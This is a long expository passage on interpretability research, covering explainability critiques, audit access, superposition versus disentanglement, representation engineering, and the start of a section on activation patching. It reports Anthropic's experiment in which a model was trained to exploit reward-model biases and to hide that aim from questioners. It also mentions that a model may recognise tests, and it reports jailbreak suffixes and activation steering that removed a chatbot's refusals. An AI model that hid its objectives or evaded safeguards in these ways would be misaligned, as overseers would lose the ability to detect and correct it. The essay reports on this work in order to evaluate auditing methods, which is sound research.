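Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers keep inventing such methods without first deciding what an explanation is for. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's classification, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and only 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22.

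They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques, so a bank has many to choose from. Fifteen did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. Only three gave regulatory compliance as a goal, so the survey offers little evidence about explanations that firms write for people like Marta. Most respondents thought the methods had helped, but Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more likely to reply, and that earlier studies found people enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

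The paper judges counterfactual explanations more favorably than most other kinds because they have a precise, testable goal. An accurate one can still be useless, for example if it tells applicants that they would have got the loan at a different age.

Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that claim to be useful to "stakeholders", and exempt research on model internals whose main purpose is scientific understanding. This exemption seems fair to the 2020 work on circuits, which was not offered as a way to explain decisions to the people affected, such as loan applicants. But once researchers propose using their methods to decide whether a model is safe to release, the people making that decision are stakeholders, and it is reasonable to ask whether the methods help them. Anthropic tested this in 2025.

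### A model with a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one group at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim. Four other teams then tried to discover the aim without knowing how the group had trained the model.

The aim was to get high scores from reward models. Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases. It also exploited the other five,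 which suggests that it had acquired the general aim and not just 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when questioned.

The four teams had three days to find the objective. Three teams received the model's weights and training data, so they could inspect activations, retrain the model and search the data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it.

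The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model to elicit odd behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of candidate features. An auditor can use one to see which features are active when the model adds chocolate to a savoury dish, then look for training texts that activate the same features.

The game is good evidence that auditors with extensive access can find an aim that a model has learned to hide. It is weak evidence about which kind of access matters, because only one team failed, and that team lacked both the weights and the training data. The training data may have mattered most, because it contained the documents that had taught the model about the biases. An aim that arose by accident might leave no such evidence. People who join an auditing game also expect to find something, whereas a company examining a new model doesn't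 know whether there is anything to find. In a later project, Anthropic had an AI agent investigate the same model. The agent usually failed when working alone and did better when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts.

Even so, the game meets the demands of Moshkovitz and colleagues better than most of the papers they surveyed, because it had real users, a definite task and a known correct answer.

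### Why the methods don't transfer

| | Marta's loan | The auditing game |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Marta, and any regulator or court she turns to | Specialists who advise on whether a model is safe to release |
| Object | One decision | The model's tendencies, including in situations nobody has tried |
| Adversary | The bank, which may choose a convenient explanation | The model, which may conceal its aim |
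| Standard of success | Marta can understand the decision and contest it | The auditors can name the hidden objective |
| Remedy | Corrected data, human review, a new decision or compensation | Retraining, extra safeguards or no release |

A counterfactual explanation would have been little use to Anthropic's teams. It could have shown that the model adds chocolate when somebody asks for a recipe but not when they ask for directions. That describes one symptom, and the auditors had to find what dozens of unrelated symptoms had in common. They would also have needed to think of asking for a recipe. Attributing the model's answer to words in the request has the same weakness, and some saliency maps also fail randomisation tests.

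The auditors' methods would not help Marta either. Three days of expert work on a model's internals might produce a list of features and how they interact, which is close to the detailed description of every step that the EU judges ruled out. The list would describe how the bank's model treats people in general, but she needs to know about her own application. She also couldn't change a feature in the network, though she may be able to pay off €2,000 of debt.

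Faithfulness also matters differently in the two cases. If the bank correctly tells Marta that €35,000 would have been enough, she can act on it without knowing how the model works inside. An auditor may correctly predict what a model will do in a thousand tests and still miss the model's aim, because the model may have recognised the tests. The safety researchers' complaint about weak XAI explanations therefore holds for their own work, but it is a poor criticism of an explanation meant for a borrower. Accountability researchers would make the equivalent mistake if they dismissed work on circuits because no borrower could understand it.

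### Auditors who need to look inside

The two jobs overlap when an outside auditor examines a company's model on behalf of the people it affects. The auditor is a specialist, as in Anthropic's game, but the company may have something to hide, as in Marta's case. Stephen Casper and colleagues addressed this situation in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, presented at FAccT in 2024.

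Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send queries to a system learn only about the queries they happen to try. Auditors who have the model's weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, study its activations, and retrain it to see whether it has abilities that normal use doesn't bring out. Casper and colleagues said auditors also need "outside-the-box" access, meaning information such as the training data, the code and the results of the company's own tests. They replied to the objection that this would put trade secrets at risk by saying that auditors can run their analyses on the company's computers without holding a copy of the model.

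Anthropic's game fits this argument, since the three teams with both kinds of access succeeded. The 2025 ruling also fits, since it lets a firm withhold its formula from the applicant but not from the regulator or the court.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the system. Marta's bank uses a rule with three weights, and an auditor could work out the weights and confirm that the rule adds no hidden constant from the scores of four well-chosen fictional applications. To check whether a more complicated credit model treats women worse than men, an auditor could submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, without looking inside the model. This test would miss indirect discrimination through inputs such as time in the job, which the auditor would need data on real applicants to detect. Language models accept any text, and no set of queries comes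 close to covering what people may type. The case for looking inside is therefore strongest for language models, the systems that worry safety researchers most.

### How far apart the researchers are

Casper and colleagues' paper brought an argument familiar in AI safety to an audience concerned with accountability. To find out how common such exchanges are, Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 100,000 published at twelve conferences, including FAccT, between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each author by the mix of safety and ethics keywords in their papers.

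Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors, compared with about half if they had paired up at random. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels.

The overall figure of 83.1% needs careful reading because 51% of these authors had used keywords from both lists and so belonged to neither camp. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, which yield exactly 83.1% overall if links to the mixed authors are left out. The result would then mean that safety specialists seldom write with ethics specialists, but it would reveal little about the larger group who do some of both.

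Roytburg and Miller also stress that few people connect the safety and ethics camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of this concentration is therefore not specific to safety and ethics, and would appear in any similar network where a few people write many of the papers.

The gap that Roytburg and Miller measured also lies partly between ethics researchers and technical machine learning researchers of all kinds, many of whom have no particular interest in dangerous AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares its own classification with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers that appear in both collections. Of the papers Roytburg and Miller classed as ethics, 81.1% were also ethics under the new scheme, but only 27.3% of their safety papers were still safety. Most of the rest moved to general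 machine learning or to "reliability", a class that includes work on making models robust to unusual inputs. *Whose Safety?* attributes the difference to Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety, which is a legitimate choice.

Roytburg and Miller counted explainability papers as safety, but the newer classification put 18.3% of them under ethics, 19.2% under safety and 44.5% under reliability. Neither study shows how often people who explain credit decisions work with people who audit language models. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and company web pages, where most safety-motivated interpretability appeared until mid-2023, so their data would miss many of the people who did that work. They think ethics and safety researchers should collaborate, and suggest using mechanistic interpretability for the audits that ethics researchers have called for.

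## Superposition and disentanglement, two names for overlapping problems

In a 2023 forum essay, Stephen Casper accused safety-motivated researchers of using new names for problems that others were already studying. The safety researchers had written a great deal about "polysemanticity" and "superposition", while a larger group of machine learning researchers had spent about a decade on "entanglement". Casper thought the new vocabulary might have isolated the two groups from each other, though he allowed that he could be wrong about some details.

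A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network has more features to store than dimensions, so the features overlap. A representation, meaning all of a layer's activations together, is entangled if it mixes properties that a researcher would like to read separately.

### Casper's precedents

The earliest precedent Casper cites is a 1989 article by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe on how groups of brain cells might encode information. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) borrowed an example from it. Suppose a brain has to tell apart sixteen pictures, each showing one of four shapes in one of four colours. It could use sixteen neurons, one for each picture, or eight neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour. It could also use only four, since four neurons that are either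 on or off have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns.

People have called both smaller codes "distributed", which has caused confusion. The eight-neuron code keeps shape and colour separate. The four-neuron code represents more items than it has neurons, as in superposition, but it works only if the brain never has to represent two pictures at once.

In *Representation Learning*, the next precedent, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) suggested that machine learning often fails because a representation hides the separate causes, or "factors of variation", behind the data. In a photograph of a face, for instance, the lighting and the angle of the head both affect almost every pixel. They wanted learning algorithms to disentangle such factors without anyone labelling them, and listed assumptions about the world that might help. One was sparsity, meaning that only a small fraction of the possible factors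 matter for any given observation. The superposition hypothesis also assumes sparsity.

Casper's third precedent is about words. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and older language software used a single list for each word, however many meanings the word had. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that the meanings sit in "linear superposition" within that list. For "tie", they proposed

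v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(clothing) + α₂ v(drawn match) + α₃ v(fastening) + …

where each v is the list that the word would have had if it had only that meaning, and each α is the share of the word's uses that have it.

To test this, they made ambiguous words by merging pairs of unrelated words throughout Wikipedia, then compared each merged word's embedding with the one their formula predicted. For one widely used type of embedding, the average similarity was 0.91 with a thousand merged pairs and 0.77 with thirty thousand, where 1 means that the two embeddings point the same way.

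Arora and colleagues also recovered the meanings, using sparse coding, a method from neuroscience that rebuilds each embedding from a few entries in a shared dictionary. Their dictionary had about 2,000 entries, and embeddings of that period usually had a few hundred dimensions, so they were already looking for more directions than dimensions.

### What the Olah papers cited

The safety-motivated work on this subject began with *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017). They generated images that strongly activated particular neurons in an image classifier, and found one neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars. They concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. Their nineteen references include neither *Representation Learning* nor the paper on word senses.

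In 2020, Olah and colleagues called neurons that respond to several unrelated features "polysemantic". In one of their examples, a neuron that detects cars by their windows above wheels feeds into a layer with no car neuron. The network spreads the car feature over several neurons in that layer that mainly detect dogs. The researchers called this "superposition". They thought it saved neurons for other tasks, and that a later layer could still tell cars from dogs as long as the two didn't appear together.

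They wrote that the problem of polysemantic neurons is "essentially the problem studied in the literature of disentangling representations", but added that this literature tended to focus on known features in generative models, which produce data such as images. They cited no paper from it. They must have known the field, because the essay thanks Aaron Courville, who wrote *Representation Learning* with two others, for comments, and its references include an earlier paper by the same three and a colleague.

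Their description of the field was also only partly correct. By about 2016, disentanglement researchers were training models without labels for the factors, though they mostly evaluated those models on images whose factors they knew.

### Three features in two dimensions

Whether superposition was a new idea depends on what the hypothesis claims, which a small example can show. Take three features and only two numbers in which to store them. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

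w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store an input, the network multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds the results. To read a feature back, it measures how strongly the stored pair points along that feature's arrow by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. This sum is 1 for an arrow with itself and −0.5 for any two different arrows. A rectifier then sets negative totals to zero.

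| Active features | Stored pair | Readings before the rectifier | Readings after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly. If two equally strong features are active, it recovers each at half strength, and if three are, they cancel out. If one feature has strength 1 and another 0.4, the network recovers the stronger one as 0.8 and loses the weaker one.

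These errors matter little if the features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others and always at full strength. Then exactly one feature is active in 13.5% of inputs, and two or more are active in only 0.7%. The triangle's average squared error is about 0.004. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average value for the third, which has an error of about 0.048, twelve times as much. If each feature were present in half of inputs, the triangle's error would be 0.56 and the alternative's 0.25. The triangle has the lower error whenever each feature is present in less than a third of inputs.

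Elhage and colleagues write the general version as

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature strengths, h is the shorter list that stores them and x′ is the attempt to recover x. The columns of W are the arrows, Wᵀ is the same table of numbers turned on its side, and ReLU is the rectifier. The constants b let the network shift each reading up or down before the rectifier acts, and are zero in the triangle example. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the error

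L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

The rectifier makes the difference. Without it, the error behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum penalizes leaving features out, since ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of feature i's arrow, and the second penalizes overlap between arrows. If all three features are equally important, the triangle scores 0 + 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, while dropping one feature and storing the others at right angles scores 1. Shortening the triangle's arrows can lower its score to 1 but no further, so a network without a rectifier gains nothing from superposition. With a rectifier, the negative overlaps add no error when only one feature is active, and the triangle's score for such inputs falls to 0.

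Elhage and colleagues trained networks like this and found that they learned such arrangements on their own. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important when the features were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced some of the main results.

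The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but its features were known only because Elhage and colleagues had invented them, and nobody has a list of the features in a real network. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry was probably peculiar to small models, but they pointed to indirect evidence for superposition in large ones. For example, the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises in later layers, where features are more specialised and therefore rarer.

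Polysemantic neurons are common. According to the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, and only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons can store two features as arrows at right angles to each other, each halfway between the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but a researcher can separate the features perfectly by turning the axes 45 degrees. No turn can separate the features in the triangle, because it has three arrows and only two axes.

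### What disentanglement researchers wanted

Disentanglement researchers usually study problems like the example with the tilted axes. They assume that a few independent factors produce the data, such as the position and size of a square in a set of pictures. A disentangled representation gives each factor its own coordinate, so moving the square changes one number and enlarging it changes another. Researchers never agreed on a formal definition. Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) offers a looser definition, which requires only that a simple transformation, such as a linear one, can predict the factors, ideally from a few elements of the representation.

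Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee success from unlabelled data alone. Suppose the square's position z₁ and size z₂ vary independently, each following the same bell curve centred on zero. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These new quantities, u₁ and u₂, are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that draws them at random and computes the position and size from them produces exactly the same collection of pictures as one that draws position and size directly. A method given only the pictures can't determine which pair is the "real" one, and if it separates the quantities in one pair, it mixes up those in the other.

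Locatello and colleagues' theorem extends this beyond bell curves. For two or more independent factors with joint probability density p(z) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ), there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that leave the distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one (∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere). The theorem shows that no method can succeed on arbitrary data, but a method can still succeed if its built-in assumptions suit the data. Locatello and colleagues therefore asked researchers to state those assumptions explicitly.

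They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six disentanglement methods on seven sets of simple images. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true factors to check against, and no evidence that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks.

### Where the problems coincide

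| | Disentanglement | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Separate the meaningful properties in a representation | The same |
| Usual starting point | A new model, trained to keep the factors apart | An existing model, trained for some other purpose |
| Number of properties | Fewer than the dimensions | More than the dimensions |
| How often each is present | Almost always, since every square has a size | Rarely |
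| Why single neurons are hard to read | The properties don't line up with the neurons | There are more properties than neurons |
| Best possible result | One coordinate for each factor | One direction for each feature, with some interference |

The rows on number and frequency matter most. They are the main objection in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* to treating the two problems as one. The post complains that researchers, including some senior ones, keep proposing to solve superposition with older ideas that handle only the easier case, where there are enough dimensions for every feature. Its author admits to having only skimmed the disentanglement literature, but Elhage and colleagues describe it in much the same way. They add that superposition might be one reason disentanglement has proved difficult, if generative models also store many rare features.

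The contrast is less sharp than the table suggests, because the number of properties depends partly on how people describe them. The forum post itself gives the example of a library whose books can be described in two ways. A disentanglement researcher might use two factors, language and genre, which every book has. Someone looking for sparse features would ask whether each book is in Hindi, whether it is in French, whether it is fantasy, and so on, and most of the answers would be no.

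The impossibility theorem doesn't transfer directly to superposition. It concerns factors with a smooth probability density, whereas features in the toy model are exactly zero most of the time. This makes the features' directions easier to find, because inputs with only one active feature all lie along its direction. But a search that relies on this pattern assumes that features are sparse and combine by addition. Sparse autoencoders depend on the same assumptions, which are the kind Locatello and colleagues wanted researchers to state. Interpretability researchers can also change a network's activations and observe the effect, an advantage over the methods in Locatello and colleagues' study, which had only images to learn from.

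### The replies to Casper

One reader of Casper's essay objected that reframing and reinventing ideas can be valuable, and that Casper had attacked a weak version of the case for it. Casper replied that he knew of no strong version and asked for one. The toy model may be the best example of a valuable reframing, because asking how many features fit into a space led to experiments that wouldn't have made much sense in a field that assumed there was room for all of them.

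Other readers thought that Casper overstated several equivalences elsewhere in the essay. Casper had compared mechanistic interpretability to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and one reader called it an exaggeration to say that safety researchers had reinvented or renamed that field. Another rejected the claim that detecting deception is almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model. These objections don't weaken the argument about entanglement, but they suggest that Casper was quick to treat similar problems as identical.

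Casper conceded that the 2022 paper's citations were much more thorough than those of the 2017 and 2020 papers. Elhage and colleagues discuss disentanglement, neuroscience and compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a shorter one. They quote *Representation Learning*, cite Thorpe and say that feature superposition isn't a new idea. They trace the idea in neural networks to the 2020 work on polysemantic neurons and a 2019 paper on storing several whole models in one set of weights, but they don't cite Arora and colleagues, who had used the word "superposition" and much of the mathematics in 2016.

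### How much was duplicated

Casper's charge is strongest on polysemanticity. Well before 2017, disentanglement researchers were familiar with the idea that neurons mix unrelated properties and that researchers should try to separate them. Language researchers had met the problem too. Saphra and Wiegreffe list it among the core difficulties of studying single neurons, though they credit the mechanistic community with a particular interest in solving it. Some of the remedies were also old. In another 2022 paper, Anthropic researchers made neurons in a layer compete with one another so that each would respond to fewer things. Casper pointed out that such competition, known as lateral inhibition, had a long history and that the 2012 image classifier AlexNet had used a form of it.

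The charge is weaker on superposition. Disentanglement researchers mostly assumed that a network would not have too many features to represent separately, so they had little reason to ask when it would start to overlap them. Arora and colleagues came closer to this question, but they studied finished word embeddings, in which all the meanings of "tie" are present at once. Elhage and colleagues studied features that are present for some inputs and absent for others, and showed how sparsity and a rectifier together make overlap worthwhile. This was a substantial contribution, even though the name and the basic idea already existed.

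Safety researchers may have missed a useful warning because of this separation. Locatello and colleagues tested six disentanglement methods and found them unreliable. Elhage and colleagues cite the papers that introduced two of those methods, but not the study that tested them. In 2022 they noted that superposition is hard to study in real models because nobody knows the true features. Locatello and colleagues had already trained thousands of models on data whose true factors were known, and had found that without this knowledge they could not tell which models had succeeded.

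## Representation engineering and the earlier work on probing

Later in 2023, NLP researchers made a complaint like Casper's about *Representation Engineering*. In that paper, published in October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) described how to find a direction in a language model's activations that tracks something like honesty or harmfulness, and how to change the model's behaviour by pushing its activations along that direction. Several of them, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

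In a social media post, Yonatan Belinkov called this paper "important work" but accused it of ignoring about five years of research. In a post the same year, Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe quote both posts but don't connect Andreas's to any particular paper, so he may have had a different one in mind.

### Finding a direction and pushing along it

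To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues run a set of true statements through a chatbot twice, telling it first to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and then a dishonest one. Because the statements stay the same, any difference in the activations should come mostly from the instruction. They record one layer's activations at each word of a statement and subtract the dishonest version from the honest one.

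Suppose the layer has only two neurons, and the researchers record one pair of activations for each of three statements.

| | Honest prompt | Dishonest prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Statement 2 | (5, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Statement 3 | (3, 4) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Average | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |

The direction is the average difference, v = (2, 1). Researchers call this method the difference of means because subtracting one average from the other gives the same result.

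The researchers score activations for honesty by taking their dot product with v. The first honest case scores 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10, and the other two score 13 and 10. The dishonest cases score 6, 7 and 5. The midpoint between the two averages, 8.5, can serve as the threshold. A new sentence with activations (2, 3) scores 7, so the method classes it as dishonest.

To change the model's behaviour, the researchers add v to the activations while the model is running:

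R′ = R + v = (2, 3) + (2, 1) = (4, 4)

The score is now 12, and the later layers carry on from the altered numbers as if the model had produced them itself. Subtracting v instead gives (0, 2), which scores 2. Multiplying v by a constant first makes the push stronger or weaker. Zou and colleagues also use a third operation, which removes the direction altogether:

R′ = R − (R·v / ‖v‖²) v = (2, 3) − 1.4 × (2, 1) = (−0.8, 1.6)

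Here R·v is the score, and ‖v‖², the sum of the squares of v's entries, is 5. The new score is zero, as it would be for any activations.

The difference of means requires knowing which half of each pair is the honest one. Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which points vary most. It needs no labels as long as honesty is the main thing that varies between the two halves of a pair, though a few labelled examples help establish which end of the line is the honest one. Before the analysis, they scaled each difference to the same length and reversed every second one. Applied to the three differences in the table, their procedure gives a line within four degrees of (2, 1). They usually needed between 5 and 128 pairs.

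Adding a fixed direction shifts the model's activations the same way for every input. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried computing a new difference for each input, which they called a contrast vector, by running the model on that input once with a truthful instruction and once with an untruthful one. In a further variant, they trained a small set of additional weights to imitate this shift without the extra runs.

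### What earlier researchers had shown

The score in the example is a linear probe whose weights are set by subtraction instead of training. NLP researchers had been using probes since 2016 and had found, for instance, that the lower layers of a language model hold mostly local properties of the text. They had also learned to distrust probes, because they could do well even on untrained networks. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, later studies added better baselines, such as control tasks, and limited how complex a probe could be.

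Computer vision researchers had already found directions for concepts that people choose. In 2018 Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and others at Google introduced concept activation vectors. To find a direction for "striped", they trained a linear classifier to tell a network's activations on pictures of stripes from its activations on random pictures, and took the direction from the classifier's weights. They then calculated the share of zebra photographs for which a tiny push in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". This measured how much the network's decision depended on a human concept, although the researchers weren't trying to control what the network did.

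A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To address this, Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel and co-workers developed amnesic probing (2021), which deletes a property such as part of speech from the activations, so that a linear probe can no longer find it, and then measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. Removing a direction, the third operation above, is the same kind of test.

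In 2022 Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters published a paper on what they called steering vectors. They searched for a vector that would make a language model write a chosen sentence when added to its activations, without changing the model's weights. This worked almost perfectly for sentences from a range of sources. They could also turn a negative review into a positive one by adding the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative sentences, much as the example above does with honesty.

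Earlier in 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues had set a precedent within safety-motivated research with a series of forum posts and then a paper on steering a model using the difference between its activations on two prompts. Zou and colleagues cite the posts and the paper, and compare their method with a version of Turner's. They mention concept activation vectors only in passing, alongside other vision papers. They cite later work on erasing concepts, including a paper by Ravfogel, but not amnesic probing, Subramani's steering vectors or the NLP papers on what can go wrong with probes. Belinkov's complaint was therefore fair, at least about language research.

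One experiment by Zou and colleagues shows what they might have gained from the earlier work on probing. They compared five ways of finding a direction for what they call utility, which separates pleasant situations from unpleasant ones. Logistic regression, an ordinary trained probe, was the most accurate at telling the situations apart, but pushing the activations along its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best over the whole set of tests. They concluded that accuracy alone does not establish that a direction matters, which amnesic probing had already shown for grammatical properties two years earlier.

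### What the 2023 paper added

Earlier studies had mostly dealt with grammar, sentiment or objects in photographs, in models small by 2023 standards. Zou and colleagues worked with chatbots of up to 70 billion weights and looked for properties that matter to people worried about dangerous AI, such as lying, immorality and power-seeking. They also made controlling the model a main goal, whereas Subramani had steered a model mainly to learn what its activations contained.

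Zou and colleagues tested a chatbot with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. When they attached a string of gibberish that defeats this training, the model refused only 16% of harmful requests. They then steered the model with a conditional push, which moves the activations further towards "harmful" if the model already represents the request that way, and further from it otherwise. The refusal rate rose to 83%, but on ordinary prompts the model obeyed 88% of harmless requests, down from 94%. Steering can also undo safety training. Another chatbot refused all 500 harmful requests until the researchers pushed its activations towards happiness, after which it complied with all of them.

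Their main numerical result came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A 13-billion-weight model gave the true answer the highest probability for 35.9% of the questions. This rose to 38.8% with the version of Turner's method, 42.4% with a fixed direction, and 54.0% with contrast vectors. So most of the improvement came from calculating a new vector for each input, which takes more than three times as much computing.

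Zou and colleagues' claims about reading are less well supported. The 70-billion-weight model chose the true answer only 29.9% of the time, but a direction for truthfulness picked it out in 66% to 70% of cases. They inferred that the model often knows the truth and knowingly gives a different answer. But when they asked the same model to rate how truthful each answer was, the ratings picked the right one 59.2% of the time. For the 13-billion-weight model, asking did about as well as using the direction, though the direction did far better for the smallest model. The evidence also doesn't establish that the model gives false answers knowingly. The direction's accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the truth, and the steering results show that changing the activations can improve the answers, but neither shows that the model consults its knowledge of the truth and then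 departs from it.

A forum post written soon afterwards, *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, makes a similar criticism from inside the safety community. Alexander, a widely read blogger, had presented the paper as a breakthrough in reading a model's mind. The post argues that the method should be compared with an ordinary linear probe, which as far as its author could tell worked just as well for reading. The author thought the case for control was stronger, but wanted a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of good behaviour), which Zou and colleagues had not made. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, later compared steering methods with both fine-tuning and prompting.

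The post also questions what the honesty direction represents. The direction might track whether a text involves lying rather than whether the model is about to lie, and this could explain most of the results. Zou and colleagues noticed a similar problem. Their lie detector reacted when the model only discussed the consequences of lying, and their immorality detector reacted to "use the gun" in harmless text. They acknowledged that the immorality detector might not reliably track intent.

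Even so, the post's author credits the paper with a clear framework, with combining reading and control so that each can check the other, and with showing in more cases that researchers can find directions without labels. This seems fair, and it explains why the paper attracted followers when most of its parts already existed, though it doesn't excuse the missing citations. By 2025 the field was large enough for a survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), which still called it a "novel paradigm". Researchers have also found that steering is fragile. Its effect can depend heavily on the layer and the strength of the intervention, it works poorly for some concepts, and a direction that works on average can have the opposite effect on individual inputs.

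### Hendrycks against reverse engineering

The new label also set the method apart from mechanistic interpretability, which Zou and colleagues described as a "bottom-up" approach that starts with neurons and circuits. They preferred to work "top-down" from patterns of activity across many neurons. They argued that biology is not just applied chemistry, even though living things are made of chemicals, and that we likewise shouldn't expect an account of neurons to explain honesty. They thought circuits probably could not fully explain a network even in principle, though they still wanted research of both kinds.

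Hendrycks had become less accommodating by May 2025, when he and Laura Hiscott published the essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). Google DeepMind had recently announced that it was giving mechanistic interpretability lower priority, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for more of it and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott disagreed with Amodei and argued that funders should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and assume that it will not work out.

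Part of their argument is that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation has to be short enough for a person to hold in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott list interpretability methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. One example is a 2023 DeepMind study of the Chinchilla model, in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, and these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

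Their examples are real, but the list extends beyond mechanistic interpretability. It includes saliency maps, which Olah had coined that term to get away from. They also don't hold representation engineering to the same standard. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, but don't ask whether a simpler method would have done as well. The objection about unusual cases also applies to their own approach, because a single direction for honesty leaves out far more than a circuit does, and the detector that reacted to "use the gun" failed in this way. The argument from size is stronger against a complete account of a model than against an account of one task, which is all that most work on circuits has attempted.

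They also point out that a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove whole layers, which they take as evidence that single components reveal little. This doesn't rule out circuits, because a circuit can include back-up components, but including them makes a complete description longer, and length was their main worry.

On this question Hendrycks was closer to Belinkov, who criticised him in 2023, than to Amodei. In 2022 Belinkov and Omer Antverg published a paper on the pitfalls of analysing individual neurons in language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it among the NLP criticisms of attempts to reduce a large model to the sum of its parts.

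## Swapping internal activations: parallel invention and a dispute over illusions

Zou and colleagues changed a chatbot's behaviour by adding a precomputed direction to its activations. Activation patching also alters activations while a model runs, but it takes the new values from the same model's run on a different prompt. Researchers use it mainly to find which parts of a network produce an answer. Two academic groups first applied it to neural networks in 2020, and by 2024 some of its leading users were disagreeing in print about what a successful swap proves.

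### One swap, step by step

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use this pair to explain how patching locates the part of the network that supplies the city:

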